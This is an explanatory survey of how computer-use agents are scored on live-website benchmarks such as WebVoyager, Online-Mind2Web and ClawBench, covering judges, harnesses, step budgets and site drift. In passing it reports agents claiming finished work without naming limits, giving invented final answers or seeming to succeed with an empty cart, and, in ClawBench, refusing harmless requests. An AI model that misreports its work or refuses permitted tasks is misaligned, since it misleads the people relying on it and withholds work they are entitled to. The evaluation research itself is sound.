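# Comparing computer-use agents on live websites: site drift, step limits and evaluation windows

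## What does a success rate on a live website measure?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a web browser or desktop by clicking, typing and scrolling to complete tasks given in ordinary language. Researchers often test these agents on a live benchmark, which is a fixed list of tasks to carry out on real public websites that the testers do not control. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes. This rate depends on the agent, the state of the websites on the days of the test, the software that connects the agent to the browser, how long the testers let the agent run, and who or what judges the result. Studies differ on all of these, so readers can seldom compare scores from different papers.

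### One attempt, from instruction to verdict

One task in *WebVoyager* (2024), the most widely used live benchmark, asks the agent to search for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Those dates have passed, so Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) moved the stay to January 2026 in *Fara-7B*, their report on a small Microsoft model that operates a browser.

The harness, which is the software between the model and the browser, opens a fresh browser session and gives the model the instruction and a screenshot of the page. The model returns an action, such as a click at certain pixel coordinates inside the destination box. The harness performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. Each turn of observing and acting is a step, although studies count steps differently (some harnesses let a model bundle several actions into one turn). The agent types "Bali", opens the calendar, picks the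 dates, closes a pop-up that covers the search button, reads the results, then stops and names a hotel. Awadallah and colleagues set a step budget of 100 steps, and an agent that has not stopped by then fails the task. If the connection drops or a page never loads, they treat it as an environment error and start again in a new session, up to five times. They do not retry an attempt that finished with a wrong result.

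Harnesses also differ in what they show the model. Fara-7B receives only screenshots, while the "set-of-marks" agents in the same study receive pages on which the harness has marked the elements they can use. *WebFovea* (2026) similarly distinguishes vision-based agents, which act through pixel coordinates, from agents that receive the page as an indexed list of its elements. An agent with the list can choose the check-in date by its number, without having to place the cursor on a small calendar square.

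The screenshots, the actions and the final answer make up the trajectory. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, reads some or all of it and decides whether the attempt passed. Judging is harder than it sounds, because an agent that picked the wrong week will often still report that it has found the hotel. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a test by the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without naming any limit.

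Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?* that WebVoyager's automatic judge often passed failed attempts because the agents' final answers contained invented claims. Their judge, WebJudge, therefore ignores the final answer. It first has a language model list the key points of the task (for the hotel, these are Bali, the two dates and any price limit). It then rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those at or above a threshold. Finally, it uses the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the attempt succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with human annotators on 85.7% of attempts.

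Judges also mark some successful attempts as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five web, enterprise and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures, and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In most of these, the evaluator had rejected a valid result; in the rest, the task itself was broken. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't estimate how many passes were undeserved, and the two kinds of error may not cancel out.

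### The main live benchmarks

WebVoyager introduced a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 popular sites and an agent of the same name, and reported that the agent succeeded on 59.1% of tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4V as the judge. About a year later, several developers were reporting success rates close to 90%. Xue and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy, so they tested a deliberately simple agent that typed one query into Google, clicked a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. A fair part of a WebVoyager score may therefore come from tasks that an agent can solve through a Google search, with little use of the website itself.

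Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites, many of them taken or adapted from Mind2Web, an older collection of crowdsourced tasks on saved pages. A task's difficulty depends on how many steps human annotators needed to do it: up to five is easy (83 tasks), six to ten is medium (143) and eleven or more is hard (74). The crude search agent solved 22% of a sample. Among the six real agents, which were told not to use Google, OpenAI's Operator did best at 61.3% by human marking, and four of the others scored around 30%.

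Mind2Web-Live, which *WebCanvas* introduced in 2024, comes from the same source but uses a different scoring method. Its 542 tasks include 2,439 intermediate checks, or "key nodes", such as reaching a particular address or element on the way to the goal, and the agent earns credit by passing them. Xue and colleagues say the benchmark has only around 100 tasks, presumably counting just the test set, and object that such checks break when a site changes.

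DeepShop covers shopping. WebTailBench, which Awadallah and colleagues released with Fara-7B, has 609 tasks in eleven categories, including flights, hotels, job applications, shopping lists and price comparisons across sites. An agent that correctly reports a sold-out booking gets full credit. They built it partly because they were dissatisfied with Online-Mind2Web, where by their count about a quarter of the instructions are only to "browse", "find" or "view" something. On that reading, an Online-Mind2Web score measures navigation more than getting things done.

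The choice of benchmark alone can change an agent's success rate a lot. Awadallah and colleagues ran GPT-5 in their set-of-marks harness on all four benchmarks they used, always with the 100-step cap. It scored 90.6% on WebVoyager, 60.4% on WebTailBench, 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 49.1% on DeepShop.

### Why test on sites nobody controls?

A tester who hosts a copy of a website can reset it before every attempt so that each agent sees the same pages. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models for operating screens, uses one such benchmark, REAL, which has 112 tasks on 11 replicas of real web applications. Hosting a copy also allows stricter judging. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) scores agents on WebVoyager-Static, an offline version of the 643 WebVoyager tasks, and checks the site's database after each attempt. That check catches agents that appear to succeed when the cart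 is empty or the booking never went through. Five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 percentage points lower on the offline version than in their self-reported live results. Both the pages and the judge differed between the two versions, so the gap does not show how much of the drop was due to lenient live judges.

The argument against testing agents on copies of websites is that the copies cover too little. Xue and colleagues point out that saved pages are always incomplete, so an agent can do little except follow the path that the original annotator took. If nobody saved the page that appears after filtering Bali hotels by guest rating, an agent that uses the filter cannot continue, even if filtering was a sensible step. Working replicas solve that problem, but few exist because modern sites take so much work to replicate. WebArena, the best-known set, has 812 tasks on five sites.

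Live sites also contain things that replicas tend to leave out. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists changing layouts, A/B tests (in which a site shows different visitors different versions), variation by region or account, and defences against automated visitors. An agent that will book real hotels has to cope with all of them. These features also make it impossible to repeat a live test exactly, which the researchers accept in exchange for realism.

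Another problem with testing on real sites is that a successful agent would actually buy the ticket or send the job application. ClawBench lets the agent work through to the end of the task, then intercepts the final request before it reaches the server. Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-7B to stop before any binding step. A "completed" purchase on a live benchmark therefore usually means that the agent had the order ready to submit.

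### The score as a function of its conditions

Write A for the agent, T for the task set (the n tasks that the testers actually score), W for the state of the websites during the test, B for the step budget, H for the harness and J for the judge. The reported score is then

S(A, T, W, B, H, J) = (1/n) · Σ J(i, τᵢ)

where the sum runs over the tasks i in T. Here τᵢ is the trajectory that results when agent A attempts task i through harness H, on sites in state W, with at most B steps, and J returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. W has to cover whatever the site serves to that particular visitor, so the tester's location and any bot checks belong in it. The trajectory is also partly a matter of chance: the same agent on the same afternoon may succeed once and fail once, which is why Awadallah and colleagues average three runs.

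Changing T requires no new test. The agent in *Back to Basics* (2026) scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on a subset of 536, chosen to exclude outdated tasks and tasks that no agent could complete from the testers' network. The judge had passed only 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so removing them raised the success rate. Changing the judge can have a larger effect. On TIGER-Lab's public *ClawBench* leaderboard, one agent's final request had the right form in 48.46% of 130 tasks. The same runs scored 18.46% when a language model also checked whether the content of the request matched the instruction.

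Now take two agents and bundle everything except the agent into C, the conditions. The difference between two published scores splits into two parts:

S(A₁, C₁) − S(A₂, C₂) = (S(A₁, C₁) − S(A₂, C₁)) + (S(A₂, C₁) − S(A₂, C₂))

The first part compares the agents under the same conditions, and the second measures how the change in conditions affects agent 2's score. If C₁ and C₂ are the same, the second part is zero and the gap in scores measures only the difference between the agents. Two papers normally give only the left-hand side, so when C₁ and C₂ differ, a reader cannot work out the size of each part.

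Princeton's HAL leaderboard lists results for the same models in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. According to its *Online Mind2Web* page, GPT-5 scored 42.33% in SeeAct. Its *Browser Use* page gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a high reasoning setting, 39.33% in Browser-Use. Based on those two results alone, GPT-5 leads by 3 points. Within SeeAct, however, GPT-5 led by 12 points, because Claude scored 30.33% there. Within Browser-Use, GPT-5 scored 32.00% and trailed Claude by more than 7 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes of these gaps are not very reliable.

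The reversal complicates the idea of isolating the agent. Matched conditions clearly show which model does better in one harness, on one set of tasks, at one time, but the result may change in another harness. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which measure each model inside one software stack. A company that sells a model and harness as one product can reasonably count the harness as part of A, but the score then measures the product and is weaker evidence about the model.

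### Where scores stand in late 2026

Published scores now range from nearly 100% to about a third, depending mostly on the task and who grades it. Of the three Online-Mind2Web figures below, two come from Steel.dev's *online mind2web*, a third-party leaderboard, and one comes from a table of published results in *HyWe* (2026).

| Tasks | Agent | Score | Conditions | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
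| 52 office tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | Screenshots only; 120 turns for most tasks; a program grades the saved file, with partial credit | Artificial Analysis |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browser Use | 97.0% | Different judge from OpenAI's | Steel.dev |
| WebVoyager, edited | UI-Venus-2-27B | 93.4% | About 48 tasks removed and 50 given new dates | *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* |
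| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | OpenAI's own figure and judge; raw data not public | Steel.dev |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.5 | 74.7% | Published result, not a new run | *HyWe* |
| WebRetriever, 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | People verified the results | *WebFovea* |
| ClawBench, 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | OpenClaw harness; 30-minute limit; a language model judges against a human's run | Zhang and colleagues |

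The office test is about as controlled as a browser test can be. Agents use the real Office websites, but the testers supply the files, and no language model helps grade the results. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line account for most of the points the leading agents lose. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder but found none that was fair and still separated the top models. However, the test's 98% score averages partial credit, so a strict pass-or-fail count of the same attempts could only be equal or lower.

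ClawBench tests agents on tasks such as placing an order, booking an appointment or applying for a job. None of the eight models tested completed 68 of the 153 tasks. Bot checks stopped some attempts. In others, the agent refused a harmless request or filled in the whole form without pressing the final button. The automatic judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the top-scoring model, but this does not appear to have inflated that model's score, since human reviewers scored it slightly higher (34.64%) than the judge did.

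OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web, but the model scored only 6.5% on ClawBench. In the OpenClaw harness, it averaged only 13 tool calls per task and often quit early, so the low score may reflect how that model and harness work together as much as the difficulty of the tasks. The Online-Mind2Web scores are also hard to interpret, since taken at face value they would mean that GPT-5.5 is 18 points worse than its predecessor.

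The gap between 98% on the office test and 33.3% on ClawBench does not measure how much harder the open web is, because the office test also used a later generation of models, different tasks, another harness and more generous scoring. Newer models may already have closed some of the gap. Running one current model on both task sets, with the same harness and pass-or-fail scoring, would show how much of it remains.

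## How far apart are published scores for the same agent?

OpenAI's browser agent has scored between 61% and 87% on versions of WebVoyager, and between 43% and 61% on Online-Mind2Web. Several outside teams have tested it, so these scores show roughly how much results can vary while the agent stays more or less the same.

### One agent, seven scores

In January 2025 OpenAI announced a model called Computer-Using Agent, together with Operator, a product that runs the model in a browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the agent scored 87% on WebVoyager. Developers can also use a version of the model, computer-use-preview, through an API, but they have to supply the browser and the rest of the harness themselves.

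Two outside teams tested Operator. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 68.6% of tasks on a revised version of WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues ran it on Online-Mind2Web. Operator had no API, so they collected its actions and screenshots from the product's web page.

Two other teams tested the API version of OpenAI's model, computer-use-preview. Awadallah and colleagues ran it in October and November 2025, and Browserbase, which hosts browsers in the cloud, tested it at about the same time. Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* gives its test conditions, which were the same for every model. VentureBeat's *Google's AI can now surf the web for you* gives the WebVoyager score from Browserbase's tests of OpenAI's model, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* gives the Online-Mind2Web score.

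| Tester | Benchmark | Version | Tasks | Step budget | Judge | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | WebVoyager | Model in Operator's browser | 608 | 200 | GPT-4o | 87.0% |
| Awadallah and colleagues | WebVoyager | computer-use-preview | about 595 | 100 | GPT-4o | 70.9% |
| Akkil and colleagues | Emergence WebVoyager | Operator | 535 | – | People | 68.6% |
| Browserbase | WebVoyager | API | – | 75 | – | 61.0% |
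| Xue and colleagues | Online-Mind2Web | Operator | 300 | – | People | 61.3% |
| Browserbase | Online-Mind2Web | API | – | 50 | – | 44.3% |
| Awadallah and colleagues | Online-Mind2Web | computer-use-preview | 300 | 100 | o4-mini | 42.9% |

On Online-Mind2Web, Operator's highest and lowest scores are 18 points apart, and little of that gap comes from the choice of judge. Xue and colleagues used human annotators for the highest score, 61.3%, while Awadallah and colleagues used WebJudge with o4-mini for the lowest. When Xue and colleagues applied the same judge to their own Operator attempts, the score was 58.3%. The remaining gap of about 15 points comes from everything else, including at least six months of changes to the websites, any changes to the model, the step budget and the browser.

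The choice of browser may explain the difference in scores. In *CUA eval extra information* (2025), a supplement on its test methods, OpenAI explains that it used Operator's browser because the model relies on seeing the search bar and the back and forward buttons on the screen. Awadallah and colleagues connected the model to a browser through Playwright, a browser automation tool, and its screenshots may not show those buttons. Neither team ran the model in both browsers, so this explanation is a guess.

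A competitor's apparent lead also depends on which of these scores a reader uses. Google lists two scores for OpenAI's model, 61.3% from the benchmark's official leaderboard and 44.3% from Browserbase's tests. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Computer Use leads by 7.7 points on the leaderboard and by 21.4 points in Browserbase's tests. On WebVoyager, even the order is uncertain. Gemini scored 79.9% and OpenAI's model 61.0% in Browserbase's tests, according to VentureBeat, but OpenAI reports 87% for its model.

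### Why the fall from 87% to 68.6% does not measure site drift

Akkil and colleagues point out that their result for Operator is 18.4 points below the one OpenAI reported. The test itself had changed, so the gap can't be attributed to ageing websites alone.

They estimate that about 15% of the original WebVoyager tasks ask for facts that a language model may have learned in training or could find with one search, such as the men's 100-metre world record. They replaced these tasks with harder ones, such as finding an earnings target in an Adobe press release. They also named the required website in every task and failed any attempt that ended on a different site. Under the original wording, an agent that got stuck on Allrecipes could use a search engine to look for a vegetarian lasagne recipe. Two researchers marked each attempt against written criteria, whereas OpenAI had used GPT-4o to do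 the marking.

Some of the changes probably helped Operator. The new tasks have dates a few weeks ahead and clearer wording, and a person may solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. Wording can greatly affect Operator's results. In OpenAI's own trials, it found a suitable London concert hall in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and suggested using the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 without either.

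Akkil and colleagues list OpenAI's judge and the number of tasks OpenAI removed as unknown, but OpenAI had published both. According to its supplement, OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks, gave the model one attempt at each of the others and used WebVoyager's automatic judging method with GPT-4o. OpenAI also warned that its result might not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because testers had removed different tasks at different times.

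A rough calculation shows that the gap could arise without any site drift. Fara-7B, the small Microsoft model, scored 11.5 points lower on WebVoyager when people judged it than when GPT-4o did. If the same correction applied to Operator, its 87% would become 75.5%. If Operator had also solved all the easy tasks, which made up 15% of the set, its success rate on the rest would be (75.5 − 15) / 85, or about 71%. The harder replacement tasks and the rule about the named site could account for the remaining two or three points. Nobody has tested either assumption on Operator, and drift may well have contributed, but the two scores aren't enough to determine how much.

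### Eleven WebVoyager evaluations and their rules

Akkil and colleagues collected the conditions of eleven WebVoyager evaluations, most of them by companies testing their own agents. The table below follows theirs, except that the Operator row uses OpenAI's supplement. Their score for the original WebVoyager agent is slightly lower than the 59.1% its developers reported.

| Agent | Tasks scored | Judge | Location | CAPTCHAs and rate limits | Success rate |
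| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager | 643 | People and automatic | Unknown | Unknown | 57% |
| Wilbur | 643 | Automatic, 1 screenshot | Unknown | Count as failures | 53% |
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | India | Count as failures | 73.2% |
| Agent-E with self-checking | 643 | One person per task | India | Count as failures | 81.2% |
| Runner H | Unknown | Automatic, 5 screenshots | USA | Unknown | 67% |
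| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic, then people re-check failures | Unknown | Unknown | 89% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic | Unknown | Unknown | 85.8% |
| Convergence | 640 | Automatic, 15 screenshots, then people check all | Unknown | Unknown | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Some removed | Three people per task | Unknown | Unknown | 83.5% |
| Project Mariner with tree search | Some removed | Three people per task | Unknown | Unknown | 90.5% |
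| Operator | 608 | Automatic, GPT-4o | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |

The three highest scores are within 3.5 points of each other, and each was judged by a different method. All six evaluations that removed tasks had higher scores than the four that kept the full set. This suggests that a ranking by success rate partly reflects the testers' rules, though the six mostly tested newer agents, which may also explain the difference.

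### The same agents on harder tasks

*An Illusion of Progress?*, by Xue and colleagues, tested six agents on the same 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. Each attempt started on the relevant site, and at least two people marked every result, with a third settling disagreements. Xue and colleagues also scored the same attempts with WebJudge, once using GPT-4o and once using o4-mini.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
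| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

The "illusion" in the title refers to the bottom four rows. SeeAct dates from early 2024, yet three later agents did no better. Browser Use had reported 89% on WebVoyager but solved 30% of these tasks.

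Task difficulty probably contributes more to such drops than lenient judging does. The six agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard ones. On the easy tasks, Operator scored 83.1%, close to its 87% on WebVoyager. Lenient judging cannot be the main reason, because people marked Agent-E's attempts on both benchmarks and its score still dropped from 73.2% to 28.0%.

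The evidence for a lack of progress is narrower than the title suggests. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on the same version of GPT-4o with a 25-step limit, so their similar scores mostly show that newer harnesses added little to that model under that limit. The two agents with newer models scored about twice as high, but they also had easier conditions in one respect. Claude 3.7 could take 50 steps, and Operator ran in OpenAI's own browser, often for more than 100 screenshots.

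### How much does the judge change the score?

Researchers usually describe a judge by how often it agrees with people. That figure alone does not show how far the judge moves a success rate, because wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out. If a judge wrongly passes P attempts out of n and wrongly fails F, then

agreement = 1 − (P + F) / n

error in the success rate = (P − F) / n

*StructAgent* (2026), a paper on agents for long tasks, reports both types of error for a judge modelled on WebJudge. The judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts (86%). It wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14, which made the success rate 4.7 points too low. If all 21 errors had been wrong passes, agreement would still have been 86%, but the success rate would have been 14 points too high.

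The same equations give the judge's errors for Operator's row in the table above. With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 83.7% of Operator's 300 attempts. People passed 184 attempts and the judge passed 175, so the judge wrongly passed 20 and wrongly failed 29. With GPT-4o, agreement was similar (81.8%), but most of the errors were wrong passes. The judge wrongly passed about 14% of attempts and wrongly failed about 4%, which made Operator's score 10.5 points too high.

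Changing the model inside WebJudge therefore moved Operator's score by 13.5 points, with no new attempts at the tasks. Across the six agents, the change ranged from 8 to 14 points. This matters when comparing papers that use different judge models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report 66.4% on Online-Mind2Web for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with *RMSWeb*, their method for small web agents. Fara-7B, which is about the same size, scored 34.1%. But Liu and colleagues ran WebJudge with GPT-4o, while Awadallah and colleagues ran it with o4-mini. The different judge models could explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

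A constant error would at least leave the ranking intact. Yutori, a company that makes an agent called Navigator, published both human and WebJudge scores for four agents, which Steel.dev lists:

| Agent | People | WebJudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge scored three of the agents 12 to 14 points lower than people did, but it scored Claude 4.5 about 4 points higher. Claude 4.5 ranked last under human marking and second under WebJudge. These results come from one vendor, so they are weak evidence about which agent is best, but they show that a judge can score one agent too low and another too high.

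WebVoyager's original judge agrees with people less often than WebJudge does. Xue and colleagues found that it disagreed with people on 18 to 29% of Online-Mind2Web attempts, depending on the agent and the judge's model. Akkil and colleagues cite that paper for a range of 20 to 40%, but the rates above 30% belong to two other judges in the same comparison, AgentTrek and Autonomous Evaluation. WebVoyager's judge may do better on WebVoyager's own tasks, which are shorter. Xue and colleagues found that its agreement with people fell sharply as Operator's attempts grew longer, because it has to process every screenshot at once.

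On WebVoyager, GPT-4o judged 73.5% of Fara-7B's attempts successful. Browserbase then ran new attempts with the same harness and settings, and its human annotators judged 62% successful. Both the judge and the runs changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the judge alone, but Awadallah and colleagues report that the human scores were lower for every model they compared.

#### Why judges and people disagree

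Liu and colleagues reviewed every WebTailBench attempt that the benchmark's own judge had failed and sorted the mistaken verdicts by cause. In about 42% of these mistakes, the proof of success was in the page's underlying text, which their agent could read but the judge's screenshots did not show. In another 37%, the screenshots contained the proof but the judge missed it, for example because it was on a page the judge had not selected. The remaining 21% were reasoning errors, such as inventing a requirement or failing an attempt because a valid search returned no matches. These percentages do not show how often the judge was wrong overall.

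Other disagreements are about what counts as success. WebJudge's instructions are strict about filters. If the task is to find something under $50 and the agent sets the filter to under $25, the attempt fails, even if the chosen item fits the budget. Typing all the requirements into the search box can also count as a failure. A judge that looks mainly at the final answer might pass both attempts. The difference in scores could be large for an agent like Operator, since Xue and colleagues traced 57.7% of its errors to filtering and sorting.

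Judging is even harder on live sites because there is no reference answer. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on frozen websites, so the researchers know the right answer and can give it to the judge. Its judge agreed with people on 98.5% of 200 attempts. On a live site, the correct hotel price may have changed since the morning, so the judge has to work out from the agent's trajectory whether the answer was right at the time.

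Human experts also disagree with each other. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a second expert marked one agent's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. Akkil and colleagues reached 95.9% agreement using their written criteria. WebJudge's average of about 85% is therefore not far below the agreement between two experts on loosely defined tasks, although the three figures come from different attempts.

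Lù and colleagues also compared twelve model-based judges with experts on 1,302 attempts from five benchmarks. According to the experts, about 30% of the attempts passed by even the most precise judge had failed. When the benchmarks' own scripted checks passed an attempt, they were right 83.8% of the time, but they passed only 55.9% of the real successes. Scripted checks are therefore likely to understate an agent's success rate, while a lenient model judge is likely to overstate it.

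Chance variation in the judge's scoring has a much smaller effect. Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times on the same attempts, and the success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, five runs of the judge on the same set of attempts gave scores between 85.5% and 86.3%. Rerunning the same judge will therefore produce almost the same score, including any consistent error.

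### The bias from re-checking only failures

Automatic judges make mistakes, so some testers have people correct them. Browser Use's developers had an automatic judge sort attempts into successes, failures and unknowns, then reviewed only the failures and unknowns by hand. Akkil and colleagues point out that this can bias the score only upwards, because reviewers can correct mistaken failures but never see mistaken successes.

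Operator's Online-Mind2Web attempts show how large this bias can be. WebJudge with o4-mini passed 175 of the 300 attempts, and people passed 184. If reviewers had checked only the judge's failures, they would have found the 29 wrong ones and raised the total to 204, or 68%, but left the 20 wrong passes in place. The score would have moved from 3 points too low to almost 7 points too high, even though every correction was right.

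Liu and colleagues' analysis of WebTailBench has the same limitation. They looked only at attempts that the benchmark's judge had failed, and used the errors they found to justify scoring their agents with a different judge. The new judge uses the agent's final answer and last four screenshots, and can also use the page's text. It may well recognise more real successes, but it may also accept more invented answers, and reviewing only the attempts that the old judge failed cannot show whether it does.

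In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong and colleagues also audited only failures, so their figure of 15.3% wrong verdicts can mislead in a similar way. If a benchmark gives an agent 60%, applying that error rate to the other 40% would raise the score to about 66%, but a matching audit of the passes might bring it back down to 60% or below. The sample of 150 attempts is also small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 10.4% to 22.0%.

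The audit found that 5 of 23 failures on WebArena should not have counted against the agent, because the scripted check had rejected a good answer. AssistantBench, the only one of the five benchmarks that sends agents to the open web, also had 5 such failures out of 23, but none came from the answer check. The task or its environment was broken, for example because a search engine returned an error or a CAPTCHA blocked the agent, so a better judge would not have turned these attempts into successes.

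### Browser, location and retries

Awadallah and colleagues measured some of the harness's effect while building the system that produced Fara-7B's training data. The system used several models, one of which operated the browser. They added improvements one at a time and recorded the success rate on WebVoyager, as scored by their own automatic judges.

| Change | Model operating the browser | Success rate |
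| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point for o3 | o3 | 45% |
| Show the model its full history of actions | o3 | 49% |
| Retry after environment errors | o3 | 53% |
| Use Browserbase's hosted browsers | o3 | 55% |
| Replace o3 with GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 60% |

The three changes to the harness added 10 points, twice as much as the move to a newer model. The order of the changes may have affected the size of each gain, since a retry helps less once the browser is reliable. The hosted browser, Browserbase, made a bigger difference on sites that try to block automated visitors. When the team collected training data, the verified success rate with Browserbase rose from 9% to 35% on single-item shopping tasks and from 3% to 11% on flight tasks.

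Small differences in settings can determine whether an agent can access a site. Liu and colleagues had set their browser to identify itself as ordinary desktop Chrome. This triggered the Cambridge Dictionary site's bot defences, so they ran its 43 tasks separately without the setting. Those tasks make up 7.3% of their WebVoyager set, so a team that missed the problem could have scored up to 7 percentage points lower.

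Testers also decide which actions an agent may use. According to Google's *Computer use eval additional info*, the company removed its model's "search" and "navigate" commands for its tests, presumably to make the agent work through the website it was on. A tester who leaves those commands in place gives the same model a shortcut.

The tester's location can change the task too. ESPN may hide ice hockey from its home page in some countries, Amazon changes its language, and European visitors often have to deal with a cookie banner first. Akkil and colleagues give these examples and recommend running tests from a US address, but they did not measure how much one agent's score changes between countries. Agent-E scored 73.2% from India and Runner H scored 67% from the United States, but the agents and judges also differed, so the gap does not show the effect of location.

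The effect of blocked attempts is easier to work out. Suppose websites block a share c of attempts and the agent solves a share s of the others. If testers count blocked attempts as failures, the score is s(1 − c). If they leave them out, or retry until the agent gets through, the score is s. For example, if websites block 10% of attempts and the agent solves 80% of the others, it scores 72% under the first rule and 80% under the second.

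Akkil and colleagues, like Awadallah and colleagues, allow retries only for problems outside the agent, and they state that a crash in the agent's own software doesn't qualify for a retry. Rerunning those crashed attempts would make the agent look more reliable than it is. Only three of the eleven evaluations in Akkil and colleagues' table have a known rule for blocked attempts. For the other eight, including the one behind OpenAI's 87%, a reader can't tell whether the score is closer to s or to s(1 − c).

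## How do websites change, and what happens to the tasks?

WebVoyager's tasks reflect the web of 2023 and 2024. Since then, some sites have redesigned their pages, others have started to block automated visitors, and many of the dates in the tasks have passed. Each team deletes, re-dates or rewrites tasks in its own way to deal with these changes, so two WebVoyager scores may come from lists that differ by more than a hundred tasks.

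### Kinds of site drift

Site drift can make a task impossible, make it easier or harder, or leave the task intact but invalidate the stored answer or check used to decide whether the agent succeeded. The Steam and Yelp changes in this table are hypothetical, but the tasks are real.

| Change | Example | Effect on the task | Effect on a stored answer or check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expired date | A hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024 | Impossible | No valid answer remains |
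| Changed content | A locksmith in Texas City that is "open now" | Easier, harder or impossible | Often wrong |
| Redesigned page | Steam moves the button that adds a game's extras to the cart | Easier or harder | A check tied to the old page fails |
| Removed feature | Yelp drops its filter for free wi-fi | Harder, or impossible if the information goes too | A check that looks for the filter fails |
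| New bot check | Cambridge Dictionary stops automated visitors | Impossible for a blocked agent | None |
| Regional version | ESPN hides ice hockey from its home page in some countries | Usually harder | Sometimes wrong |

Expired dates are the easiest kind of drift to predict. Akkil and colleagues counted more than 75 WebVoyager tasks with fixed dates, about 12% of the set. But an impossible booking doesn't always lower a score. In one WebTailBench task, the agent has to book a United Airlines flight from Houston to Newark between 11 February and 2 March, or say so if it can't. Reporting that the booking can't be made earns full credit, so a sold-out flight may shorten the task.

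Changed content is mostly a problem for tasks graded against stored answers. For example, the correct answer to a task that asks for a locksmith that is "open now" depends on the hour and the tester's time zone, so Akkil and colleagues changed the wording to "open at 10.00AM". AssistantBench avoids the problem by asking only questions whose answers stay the same. Xue and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, but point out that it excludes tasks that need current information and tasks that don't end in an answer, such as filling a cart.

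A page redesign can break a check even when the agent does everything right. One task in *WebCanvas* asks the agent to put all the extras for the game Dota 2 in a Steam cart. The check compares the element the agent clicked with a recorded position in the page's code, which includes "the second block" inside a named section. If Steam put one more block above the button, a correct click would fail the check. *WebCanvas* used page addresses where possible because they survive a new layout more often. For example, the check for a Yelp task that asks for limousine parking with free wi-fi looks for the text "WiFi.free" in the page's address.

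Redesigns may also hurt some agents more than others. MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's saved pages from 2023, predicted 44.3% of steps correctly on such pages, against 28.4% for GPT-4. *WebCanvas* tested both on live sites a year later, where MindAct passed 25.5% of the intermediate checks and GPT-4 passed 41.1%. MindAct may have learned the old layouts too closely. However, the live test covered only 40 tasks, and the scoring method changed along with the pages. On saved pages, a model also loses credit for any valid route that differs from the recorded one, which may have lowered GPT-4's score there.

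The same team measured the effect of regional versions of websites. An agent running GPT-3.5 in Chrome on Windows completed 16.5% of the 104 test tasks from a US address, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. The gap between the US and Singapore is small enough to ignore, since switching from Chrome to Firefox in the US moved the score almost as much, to 20.2%. The British result is harder to dismiss because the agent also passed only 23.6% of the intermediate checks there, against 40.2% in the US, so it was falling behind before the last step. Consent banners may be part of the reason. The checks may be too, since they can fail an agent that did the task if the site sends British visitors to a different URL.

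Bot checks are the one kind of drift that has probably grown because of agents. WebVoyager aimed to exclude sites that show CAPTCHAs, but Akkil and colleagues report that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now show them intermittently. They expect such restrictions to spread as agents become more common.

### How fast do tasks expire?

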